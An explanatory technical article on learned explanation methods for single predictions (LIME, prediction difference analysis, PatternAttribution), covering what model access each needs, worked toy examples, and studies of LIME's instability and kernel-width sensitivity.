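# Learned explanations of single predictions: LIME, prediction difference analysis and PatternAttribution, and whether they require changing the model

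## What it takes to explain a single prediction

Explainable AI is research into why machine learning models give the outputs they do. Some of its methods describe a model as a whole. Others try to show which parts of an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, a single prediction was based on. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defines explaining a prediction as presenting text or pictures that help a person understand how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can then decide whether to believe the model.

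A few of these methods have to learn or estimate something before they can explain a prediction. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, fits a small linear model around the one prediction. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) presents a version of prediction difference analysis that replaces patches of an image with plausible substitutes and measures how much the prediction changes. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) introduces PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate a direction for every neuron in a network. Does this learning require changing the model, either by adding parts to it or by training it again?

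### Predictions, gradients and attributions

A classifier takes an input and returns a score for each class. A neural network computes these scores through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple nonlinear step, such as a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative results to zero. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a large set of labelled examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network is called a frozen model. Each prediction is then one run from input to output, called a forward pass.

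A gradient measures sensitivity, or how fast the score would change if one number in the input rose by a tiny amount. There is one such derivative for every input number, and backpropagation computes them all in a single backward pass, which starts at the output and multiplies derivatives back through the layers. Training uses the same procedure to work out how to adjust the weights, but an explanation method can keep the weights fixed and take the derivatives with respect to the input. For an image, this gives one value per pixel. Drawn as a picture, these values are the oldest kind of saliency map, which *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes as the product of a single backward pass.

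An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define it formally for a model F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a baseline x′, which is a second input that stands for the absence of information. The attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x) relative to the baseline. For an image, the baseline might be all black. They use a baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause compare that outcome, if only implicitly, with what would have happened without the cause.

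For a linear model the job is easy, because each feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value and the contributions add up. Words in a sentence are less obliging. Suppose a sentiment model reads the two-word review "not bad" and gives it a positive score of 0.9. Deleting words and asking again produces these scores:

| Text the model reads | Positive score |
|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.9 |
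| "bad" | 0.1 |
| "not" | 0.5 |
| no words | 0.5 |

An attribution gives each word a single number for its contribution to the score of 0.9, but a word's effect can depend on the other words in the text. "Not" on its own leaves the score at 0.5, the same as for the empty text. Adding "bad" to the empty text lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.1, but adding it to a text that contains "not" raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9.

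A single prediction may have more than one right explanation. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) apply integrated gradients to a model that multiplies two features, using an input where both equal 1. This method adds up gradients along the straight line from a baseline to the input. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it, since it is the only one that changed. Both results are valid because each explains the prediction relative to a different baseline.

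Keeping or removing each word gives only four texts for "not" and "bad", but over a million for a twenty-word review. A practical method therefore has to sample some of these texts or get its information in another way.

### Five demands on the model

What a method can find out depends on what it may do with the model. There are five demands it might make:

1. Query access: being able to submit inputs and read outputs, and nothing more. The scores for "not bad" took four queries.
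2. Gradient access: being able to compute derivatives of the output with respect to the input, which normally takes the model's weights.
3. An altered backward pass: running backpropagation with different rules or different weights, while the forward pass, and so every prediction, stays as it was.
4. Architectural change: adding, removing or replacing parts of the network that compute its prediction.
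5. Retraining: fitting the weights of the explained model again. Training a separate explainer does not count.

An explanation method that needs only query access still assumes that the model gives sensible outputs for damaged inputs. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, points out that hiding words from a text model works only if the model supports masking.

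Without access to a model's gradient, one can still estimate it with enough queries, for example by slightly changing the input numbers one at a time and measuring how the output changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, though, and *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) notes that approximations of this kind may require a lot of computation. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) estimates the gradient statistically from noisy copies of the input.

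Most confusion about whether these methods change the model would probably start with the altered backward pass. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes several methods that use one. Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient passes through a ReLU, and layer-wise relevance propagation uses its own rules to pass the score back through the layers. PatternAttribution, by Kindermans and colleagues, goes further and replaces the network's weights during the backward pass. The forward pass still uses the trained weights, so the network's predictions do not change. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) note in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* that some propagation methods will not run on a new architecture until a programmer implements the propagation scheme for its new layers.

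Changing the architecture changes the network that makes the prediction. The field guide *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) uses the name "intrinsic methods" for models that produce explanations as part of their own output. Their designers either build in attention mechanisms, which weight some parts of the input more than others, or train the model jointly on its original task and on producing explanations. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) instead learn a mask over the image and leave the network unchanged. They object that feedback networks, which learn gates after every ReLU, require "architectural modification".

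Changing a model's architecture usually requires retraining, because new parts usually bring new weights. An explanation method can also require retraining without a change in architecture. For example, to find out what a feature contributed, one could retrain the classifier without that feature and compare the predictions. Zintgraf and colleagues mention this option but dismiss it as infeasible for deep networks and images. Doing this for each pixel of a 224 by 224 image would take about 50,000 training runs.

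### Two senses of "black box"

Strictly, a "black box" is a model that one can only query. Researchers also use the term loosely for a model that a method explains without modifying it, regardless of what else the method can access.

Fong and Vedaldi use the term "black box" in their title, as do Dabkowski and Gal (2017) in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. Petsiuk and colleagues, whose own method masks random parts of an image and records an object detector's output, dispute this use of the term in a footnote. They write that both methods work on any differentiable image classifier but need its weights and gradients to run gradient descent. Their own definition of a black box is stricter, "entirely prohibiting access to any of the model's internal parameters".

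A gradient method is therefore a black-box method only in the loose sense. Sundararajan and colleagues stress that integrated gradients needs no modification to the network, just a few calls to the standard gradient operator. But someone studying a commercial model through an interface that returns only scores cannot make those calls. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, accordingly classify integrated gradients as a white-box method, along with Fong and Vedaldi's. The double meaning of "black-box" also explains why *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy versions of the input, does not use the model's internals yet needs access to its gradients.

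LIME qualifies in both senses. Ribeiro and colleagues apply it to random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't explain a prediction. PatternAttribution qualifies only in the loose sense because it needs the weights going into every neuron.

Petsiuk and colleagues say that black-box methods, in their strict sense of the term, save developers time and can handle proprietary models but are typically slower to run, while white-box methods suit large-scale and real-time use.

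### When the learning happens

*OpenXAI* (2022), a toolkit for evaluating explanations, classifies its methods by whether they have to learn something and whether they need white-box access. LIME has to learn but doesn't need white-box access, and neither does SHAP, a related learned method based on game theory. The toolkit's four gradient methods need access but learn nothing. PatternAttribution, which the toolkit does not include, has to learn and also needs the model's weights, so learning is not just a substitute for access to the model's internals.

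Whether the model has to change depends more on when an explanation method learns than on whether it learns. LIME learns separately for each sample. For every prediction, it fits a new surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one only near that input, so the surrogate for one review can't be reused for the next. All of LIME's computation is therefore repeated for each sample. Ribeiro and colleagues report that this takes around ten minutes per prediction for Inception, an image classification network from Google.

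Learning can also happen once per model. Kindermans and colleagues computed the directions for VGG-16, a widely used image network, in three to four hours on four graphics processors. Each explanation afterwards takes about as much computation as one backward pass. Dabkowski and Gal also do the learning in advance, by training a second network to produce masks for the first. The patch model in prediction difference analysis roughly fits this category too. It estimates what a patch of an image is likely to contain given its surroundings, which depends on the images and not on the classifier, so one patch model could serve several classifiers.

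Even after a one-time setup, prediction difference analysis is slow because it has to query the classifier repeatedly for every image. Zintgraf and colleagues report averages of 20 minutes per image for the AlexNet network and 70 minutes for VGG.

The last option is to learn the explanations during the model's own training, as intrinsic methods do. A team has to plan for this before the model is finished, and one that already has a trained model would need to train it again. Of the three timings, only this one changes the model's weights.

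### Where the grouping comes from

The idea of treating these methods as a family comes from a remark late in Kindermans and colleagues' paper. They write that their method shares with the work of Zintgraf and colleagues and of Dabkowski and Gal the idea that to explain a model properly "one has to learn how to ...". They do not cite LIME, but it also fits this description, since Ribeiro and colleagues say that it works by "learning an interpretable model locally around the prediction".

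None of the original papers added a layer to a network or retrained it in order to explain it. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a pre-trained Inception network, Zintgraf and colleagues used publicly available copies of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, and Kindermans and colleagues used a pre-trained VGG-16. LIME needs only queries, while prediction difference analysis also needs a supply of images for its patch model. PatternNet and PatternAttribution require the weights and an altered backward pass, but they too leave the architecture unchanged. Of the three approaches, only LIME fits a new explanation model for every sample.

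## LIME: a linear model fitted around one prediction

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is based on the idea that a simple rule may describe a classifier's behaviour close to one input, even if its behaviour over all possible inputs is too complicated for such a rule. LIME makes altered copies of the input, collects the model's score for each copy, and fits to those scores a small linear model whose coefficients are the attribution.

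### From a review to a regression

The features a model uses are often hard for a person to interpret. A text classifier may turn each word into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers, and an image classifier works on three colour values per pixel. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore also describe the input using features that a person can understand. For a text, these interpretable features are the words, each either present or absent. For an image, they are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and LIME paints absent superpixels grey. LIME represents the original input x as x′, a row of ones, and a copy with some features removed as z′, where zeros mark the removed features. Each z′ corresponds to an actual text or image z that the model can score.

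Let f be the model and G a family of simple models. The explanation is the member g of G that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L measures how poorly g approximates f, and the weighting πₓ makes errors near x count for more. Ω penalizes complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model. Without this penalty, the best linear approximation for a 300-word review could have 300 non-zero coefficients, too many for a reader to learn much from.

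Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models, g(z′) = w · z′, and allow at most K non-zero coefficients. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Pick a random number of features to keep, choose that many at random, and remove the others. This gives z′ and the damaged copy z.
2. Query the model for f(z), its probability for the class that needs explaining.
3. Give the copy the weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). D is a distance, and the kernel width σ controls how quickly the weight falls as copies get further from x.
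4. Repeat until there are N copies.
5. Find the w with at most K non-zero coefficients that minimises the weighted squared loss, L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², summed over all the copies.

Solving step 5 exactly would require comparing every possible set of K features, so the paper uses an approximation called K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of linear regression that penalizes the total size of the coefficients. A high enough penalty forces them all to zero, and as the penalty falls, features enter the model one after another. K-Lasso picks K features this way and then refits their coefficients by ordinary least squares, without the penalty.

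The public code has somewhat different defaults. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) studied the October 2020 version of the text code in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. That version takes 5,000 samples and fits them by ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without forcing any to zero. When it removes a word, it removes every occurrence, so a review that uses "good" ten times loses all ten.

### Fitting "not bad"

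The review "not bad" has only four versions, so there is no need to sample. Their scores were 0.9 for the full review, 0.1 for "bad" and 0.5 for the other two. A linear surrogate has an intercept and one coefficient per word, and its coefficients depend on how much weight each of the four texts gets:

| Weights on "not bad", "bad", "not" and no words | Coefficient of "not" | Coefficient of "bad" | Surrogate's score for "not bad" |
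|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| 1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.10 |

With equal weights, the fit averages each word's effect over the cases where the other word is present and absent. "Not" adds 0.8 when "bad" is present and nothing when it is absent, for an average of 0.4. "Bad" adds 0.4 when "not" is present and subtracts 0.4 when it is absent, for an average of zero. The surrogate explains only half of the variation in the four scores (an R-squared of 0.5) because a linear model of the two words cannot represent how each word's effect depends on the other.

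Halving the weight for every missing word makes the cases where the other word is present count twice as much as the cases where it is absent. "Not" then gets two thirds of 0.8, or about 0.53, and "bad" gets about 0.13. A much narrower neighbourhood moves these values towards 0.8 and 0.4. The model and the review are the same in every row, and each row is a fair summary of its own neighbourhood. But someone who reads only the first row would conclude that "bad" is irrelevant, and someone who reads only the third that it makes the review considerably more positive.

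The last row leaves out the full review. Three coefficients can fit three texts exactly, so R-squared is 1, yet the surrogate gives 0.1 to the full review, which the model scores at 0.9. A good fit to the samples is therefore poor evidence that the surrogate matches the model near the input if few of the samples resemble that input.

Longer reviews behave similarly. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that, with many samples, LIME's explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Their approximations for a long text and a very wide kernel imply that when an effect needs p words together, LIME gives each word about 6/((p+1)(p+2)) of that effect. A single word gets all of it, each word in a pair gets half, and each of three words gets 0.3. The toy model is a sum of such effects, since its score is 0.5, minus 0.4 if "bad" is present, plus 0.8 if both "not" and "bad" are. "Not" would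 therefore get 0.4, half of 0.8, and "bad" would get the same 0.4 minus 0.4, or 0, as in the first row.

### What LIME asks of the model

Ribeiro and colleagues require an explainer to work with any model, including future classifiers. LIME meets this requirement because it only queries the model, and it can use a yes-or-no answer instead of a probability.

In the LIME paper's example, the pre-trained Inception network's top guesses for one photograph were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). LIME explained each guess separately with ten superpixels. For "electric guitar" it picked out the fretboard, which makes it easy to see why the network confused the two instruments. LIME trained only the surrogate, which had ten coefficients per class.

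The version of LIME for tables needs information about the data, but no more access to the model than the other versions. A spreadsheet has no obvious counterpart to deleting a word, so the software needs information about what other values a column might hold. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains that the default code splits each column into four bins with equal shares of a data set, picks a bin at random for every column, and draws a value from within that bin. For each column, the interpretable feature is whether the new value falls in the same bin as the original. The data need not be the set that trained the model, and a user can supply the bin boundaries and averages directly.

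LIME's running time depends on the number of samples and how long the model takes to score each one. In 2016, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples took under 3 seconds on a laptop without a graphics processor, compared with about ten minutes for Inception. These times are out of date, since the work is a large batch of forward passes and runs faster on newer hardware. The number of queries still matters when someone else hosts the model, because each query may then cost money, as Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues point out in *Locally Invariant Explanations*.

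### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models whose reasoning they could check. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each model to ten features for any one review. A good ten-word explanation should recover the words that the model used. LIME found over 90% of them on average, for both kinds of model and both products. A greedy method that removes one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged. However, these were easy cases for LIME, because a logistic regression is already nearly linear and a model that uses ten words is far simpler than Inception, which has about 23 million parameters.

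The researchers next tested whether simulated users could tell from an explanation alone if a prediction was trustworthy. They labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when those features were removed. With LIME, the simulated user removed the untrustworthy words from the linear surrogate and checked whether its prediction changed. LIME's users judged most accurately on both sets of reviews and for all four types of model. The comparison was slightly uneven, because two of the three rival methods give no weights, so their users had to reject any prediction whose explanation contained even one untrustworthy word.

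In another simulation, users chose between two random forests that did equally well on validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on test data. The worse forest tended to rely on artificial features the researchers had planted. The users' success also depended on which predictions were explained to them. The paper's SP-LIME procedure selects a few predictions whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible without repetition. In 800 runs, users given LIME explanations selected this way picked the better forest most often.

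The studies with people used a classifier that separates posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in a well-known collection of newsgroup posts. It scored 94% on held-out posts, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which occurs in 22% of the training examples, nearly always on the atheist side. On web pages about the same subjects, its accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned-up posts scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would have favored the wrong classifier. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk with no training in machine learning compared explanations from the two classifiers and chose which would do better in the real world. Each setting had 100 participants. Most chose correctly with explanations from either LIME or the greedy method, but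 LIME's explanations led to better results.

In a follow-up, ten workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore, and the researchers trained a new classifier for each worker without those words. Two more rounds with new workers produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved considerably, and each sequence of three rounds took about 11 minutes of human effort. LIME produced the explanations from the existing classifier before people used them for retraining.

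The best-known experiment involves huskies and wolves. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a course in machine learning, ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same pictures again with LIME's explanations, and answered once more:

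| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The shift is large, but the study had no control group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and being asked the same question again is itself a hint. The case also favoured LIME because the flaw was a visible object in one part of the picture, which superpixels can show. Ribeiro and colleagues note that superpixels cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". They also say that a linear surrogate may fail if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits.

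### Runs that disagree

Many papers have since examined LIME's weaknesses. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys its problems with fidelity, stability and fit to particular domains. Knab, Marton and colleagues also maintain a website that tracks the many variants of LIME.

LIME's most obvious problem is that two runs on the same input can give different explanations, because it samples at random. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights the samples by proximity. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) argue in *GLIME* that these weights cause the instability. Their example is an image with 20 superpixels and a kernel width of 0.25, which they give as the default for images. A copy that lacks one superpixel has a weight of about one in nine million, and a copy that lacks half of them has a weight of around 10⁻⁷⁰. Only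 about two random copies in 100,000 keep 19 or more superpixels. Nearly all the samples therefore have a negligible effect on the fit, so the penalty on the coefficients dominates and pulls them towards zero.

To see how much this matters, Tan and colleagues ran LIME with ten random seeds on 100 photographs and compared the 20 highest-scoring superpixels from each run. Even with over 2,000 samples, the Jaccard index (shared items divided by distinct items) was about 0.4, which means two lists of 20 had roughly 11 superpixels in common. The surrogate's R-squared was close to zero.

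Their remedy, GLIME, builds the weights into the sampling, so that nearby copies are drawn more often and every copy counts equally. They report stable explanations from only 200 to 400 samples. One version still removes superpixels, and its stability at the default width is somewhat suspect. By the paper's formula, it would remove a given superpixel about once in nine million draws, so almost every sample would be the untouched image. A regression on identical images gives the same answer every time and reveals nothing about the model. A width of 1 gives a fairer test because about a quarter of the superpixels are removed, and this version still needs fewer samples than LIME. Another version adds random noise to the pixels and is closely related to SmoothGrad. In a small study, ten people rated how well explanations of correct predictions matched their own understanding, and gave GLIME 3.37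 out of 5 against 2.96 for LIME. The gap was wider for help in understanding wrong predictions, at 3.42 against 2.33.

The text version is probably less fragile. Under Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for its weights, a review that has lost half its words still has a weight of about 0.5. They also prove that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows. The number of samples their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, which is too many to be practical. But in their experiment with a review of 35 distinct words, 100 runs at the default of 5,000 samples gave results close to the theoretical values.

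Other variants try to make LIME more stable. DLIME fits the surrogate to existing training examples near the input instead of random samples, though *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the surrogate can then imitate the model badly where training examples are sparse. *S-LIME* (2021) uses hypothesis tests to decide when there are enough samples for a stable ranking of the features. Tan and colleagues note that this takes a lot more computation.

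Dhurandhar and colleagues change LIME's fitting step. They draw several overlapping sets of samples and fit a linear model to each in turn, so that each model corrects what the others leave unexplained. They also cap the size of every coefficient. If a feature's effect has opposite signs in two sets, its coefficients grow to the cap in opposite directions and cancel. If the signs agree, the result tends to be the smaller value. The method therefore drops features whose effect changes sign nearby, where LIME would report an average. This is meant to help people who want to act on an explanation, such as a bank's loan applicants, who would not be helped if one were told to raise their income and a nearly identical applicant to lower it. The drawback is that a word like "bad" in "not bad", whose effect does change sign, might disappear from the explanation.

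DLIME needs training data, but none of these variants needs more access to the model than LIME does.

### How near is near?

More samples make LIME's explanation stable, but it still depends on the kernel width. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose this width. In one of their examples, the word "came" counts against the prediction at a width of 0.1 and in favour of it at any width above 0.2.

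In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a model that computes 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignores eight other features. At a kernel width of 1, a slightly simplified version of LIME for tabular data gave the two relevant features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, and the rest roughly zero. It identified the right features but made one look nearly three times as important as the other, although the model weights them equally. At a width of 0.53, x₂ dropped out of the explanation while x₁ stayed in. They prove that for a linear model each coefficient equals the model's partial derivative times a factor that depends on the width, and that this factor is zero at some widths. They later analysed LIME's default code and found that coefficients can cancel there too. They advise against reading much into the size of LIME's coefficients.

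A narrower kernel does not always make the explanation more faithful. *s-LIME* (2022), a different method from *S-LIME*, explains a random forest trained on a wine data set. At a kernel width of 0.1 every coefficient is zero, and increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changes the order of the features. The zeros arise because LIME simplifies its inputs into bins. If the only copies with any weight share all their bins with the original, their simplified inputs are identical, so the regression cannot estimate any feature's effect.

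Garreau and von Luxburg show that, with enough samples, LIME's explanation depends on the input only through the bins its feature values fall into. Two patients whose measurements all fall into the same bins get the same explanation, even if the model gives them different scores. A tiny change that moves a measurement into another bin can produce a completely different explanation.

The same theory also provides the strongest support for LIME. With default settings and enough samples, LIME for tabular data gives a coefficient of zero to any feature that the model ignores. For a linear model of text, each word's coefficient is about 1.36 times its true contribution, so the words' relative contributions are correct. For small decision trees that test for the presence of words, LIME gives large coefficients to the words that decide the outcome, but for trees on tabular data it can produce misleading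 artefacts. These results make LIME a fairly trustworthy guide to which features a simple model uses, but they give much less assurance about exact scores or about models with strong interactions.

### Broken sentences and fluent ones

People don't write reviews with half the words missing, so a classifier trained on ordinary reviews may respond to them unpredictably. Tables have the same problem because LIME samples each column separately and can generate a patient whose height and weight never occur together. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists ignoring dependence between features among LIME's main limitations, along with the choice of kernel width and the disagreement between runs. The neighbourhood is also less local than its name suggests. Tan and colleagues found that LIME's altered copies of an image were typically about 70% as far from the original as an all-black image was.

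Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2020), in *MeLIME*, illustrate the problem with points along a spiral. They trained a network to predict how far along the spiral a point lies, then explained a prediction where the curve runs almost horizontally. Moving along the curve there mostly changes the horizontal coordinate, but LIME gave high importance to the vertical one because it had sampled points off the spiral, where there was no training data. *MeLIME* first estimates where the data lie, samples only from there, and keeps sampling until the explanation stops changing. Its explanation gives more importance to the horizontal coordinate. LIME's explanation may still correctly describe what the network does across the plane, but most people want to know what it does with inputs that can occur.

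Unnatural samples are also a security problem, because someone can build a model to mislead LIME.

For text, a language model can fill the gaps with ordinary words. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps chosen words unchanged and has a language model replace the rest so that the sentence stays fluent. Half of the replacements are meant to preserve the classifier's label and half to change it. Twenty such sentences are enough for one explanation. An earlier method, LLiMe, lets the language model paraphrase the whole sentence, which makes it hard to tell which of several changes moved the score.

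The researchers tested explanations of BERT classifiers, which are medium-sized language networks, on 50 sentences from each of three data sets. SST-2 is about sentiment, HateXplain about hateful and offensive language, and CoLA about grammar. People had marked the words in each sentence that justified its label. The score, ROC-AUC, is the chance that an explanation ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5:

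| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM leads on all three and scores slightly above integrated gradients, a white-box method. Plain LIME does remarkably badly. Mihaila and colleagues attribute its score of 0.255 on CoLA to broken sentences that provide no signal, but an explanation without any signal would score about 0.5. The lower score means that LIME ranked the marked words low quite consistently, which a lack of signal doesn't explain. The settings may be part of the cause. The paper reports running LIME at a kernel width of 0.75, whereas Mardaoui and Garreau found a default of 25 in the text code. On the code's scale, 0.75 would give almost every damaged sentence a weight near zero.

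The measure also has a weakness, because it rewards agreement with people. A classifier may reach the right label using words that no person would mark, and a faithful explanation of that classifier would score badly. LIME-LLM might also have an unfair advantage on this test, because it tends to mask words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and a language model's choice of important words is probably close to a person's. The results show that fluent replacements yield explanations that people find more plausible, but they are weaker evidence that those explanations are more faithful to the classifier.

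Weighting is also a matter of judgement in LIME-LLM, which averages two measures of similarity, one based on shared words and the other on meaning. The paper recommends the average, but the word-based measure alone did better on CoLA (0.622) and the meaning-based measure alone on SST-2 (0.697).

LIME-LLM still only queries the classifier, but it depends on a second, much larger model to write the sentences. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing them, the 150 explanations took 58 minutes, or about 23 seconds each, while LLiMe needed 11 hours.

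## Prediction difference analysis: replacing patches and measuring the change

Unlike LIME, prediction difference analysis fits no surrogate model. The attribution of each part of the input is the change in the prediction after hiding that part. The learning happens in the hiding step, where Zintgraf and colleagues estimate what the hidden part of an image might otherwise have contained.

### Three ways to make a feature unknown

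The method goes back to a 2008 paper by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko, *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*. They defined the relevance of a feature xᵢ for a class c as the difference between two predictions: p(c | x), for the full input, and p(c | x₋ᵢ), for the input with the value of xᵢ unknown. The second number is hard to get because most classifiers need a value for every feature. They proposed three ways round this:

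1. Label the feature as unknown, which only a few kinds of classifier allow.
2. Retrain the classifier without the feature.
3. Try out the values the feature might have had and average the predictions.

Retraining is infeasible for deep networks, but researchers have used it on smaller models. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, say that their 2009 method retrained the classifier on subsets of the features and that their new method does not. Even when retraining is feasible, a classifier that never saw a feature may learn to rely on others in its place, so its prediction shows how useful the feature is for the task, not how the original model used it.

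The third option keeps the model frozen. Statisticians call it marginalising the feature:

p(c | x₋ᵢ) = Σᵥ p(xᵢ = v | x₋ᵢ) · p(c | x₋ᵢ, xᵢ = v)

The sum runs over every value v that the feature could take. The second factor is the classifier's output for an ordinary query with v filled in. The first is the probability of v given the rest of the input, which the classifier cannot provide. Prediction difference analysis has to estimate this probability from data, and that estimate is the only thing it learns.

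### Evidence in bits

The two predictions still need comparing. Zintgraf and colleagues keep the 2008 paper's measure, the weight of evidence:

WEᵢ(c | x) = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x₋ᵢ), where odds = p / (1 − p)

A positive value means the feature supports the class, and a negative value means it counts against the class. Each additional bit doubles the odds. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 would make the logarithm infinite, so the method first replaces p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K the number of classes.

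Take the review "not bad" again, with deletion as the only replacement. The full review scores 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1, or 3.17 bits. Without "not" the score is 0.1, or −3.17 bits, so "not" is worth 6.34 bits. Without "bad" the score is 0.5, or 0 bits, so "bad" is worth 3.17. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, describe two other measures, which subtract either the probabilities themselves or their logarithms:

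| Measure | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Difference in log₂ probability | 3.17 | 0.85 |
| Weight of evidence | 6.34 | 3.17 |

The first row contains the values that LIME's coefficients approach in a very narrow neighbourhood, where both methods compare the full review with copies that lack a single word. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which sorts explanation methods by how they remove features, treats the log odds as a simple substitute for the probabilities. But this substitution can change the relative importance of the words. Here, "not" matters twice as much as "bad" by two of the measures and nearly four times as much by the other.

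Deleting a word is a crude way to make it unknown. Suppose instead that only "not" and "very" could plausibly come before "bad", and that "not bad" scores 0.9 and "very bad" scores 0.1. If the two words are equally likely, the average prediction is 0.5 and "not" is worth 3.17 bits. If "not" has a 90% chance, the average is 0.82 and "not" is worth only about 1 bit, although the classifier is the same. A feature that can be predicted from the rest of the input therefore gets little credit, however strongly the classifier responds to it. The attribution depends on the replacement model as well as the classifier.

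### A model of image patches

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko simplified the first factor by assuming that features are independent, and drew each replacement from the values the feature takes across the whole data set. This works badly for photographs. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, an early version of the paper, point out that a red pixel is unlikely to appear in a clear blue sky. They therefore take the surrounding pixels into account, and replace whole patches because losing one pixel should barely affect a network's prediction.

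What they learn is a multivariate normal distribution over square patches of pixels. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels and three colours, it describes 588 numbers by their averages and by how each pair varies together. The early version estimated these from about 25,000 patches of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To replace the pixels p in the middle of a patch, given the pixels s that surround them, the method samples from the normal distribution with

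mean = μₚ + Σₚₛ Σₛₛ⁻¹ (xₛ − μₛ)

covariance = Σₚₚ − Σₚₛ Σₛₛ⁻¹ Σₛₚ

Here μ stands for the averages and Σ for the covariances. If the surrounding pixels are brighter than usual, the formula for the mean predicts a brighter middle. The covariance does not depend on the photograph at all, so a program can compute it once. The full procedure for an image, a class c, a window of k by k pixels and a patch of l by l pixels is as follows:

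1. Place the window in a corner of the image and find the larger patch around it.
2. Draw S replacements for the window, given the rest of the patch.
3. Query the classifier with each altered image and average the S probabilities for class c.
4. Compute the weight of evidence from this average and add it to the total of every pixel in the window.
5. Move the window by one pixel and repeat until it has covered the whole image.
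6. Divide each pixel's total by the number of windows that contained it.

Zintgraf and colleagues compared conditional sampling with marginal sampling, which fills the window with pixels from the same place in other photographs. For pictures of an ostrich and a saxophone, conditional sampling produced maps that concentrated more on the object. They also varied the window size. To their surprise, replacing a single pixel measurably changed the prediction, but the resulting maps were hard to read. Very large windows blurred the maps. They settled on k = 10 and l = 14.

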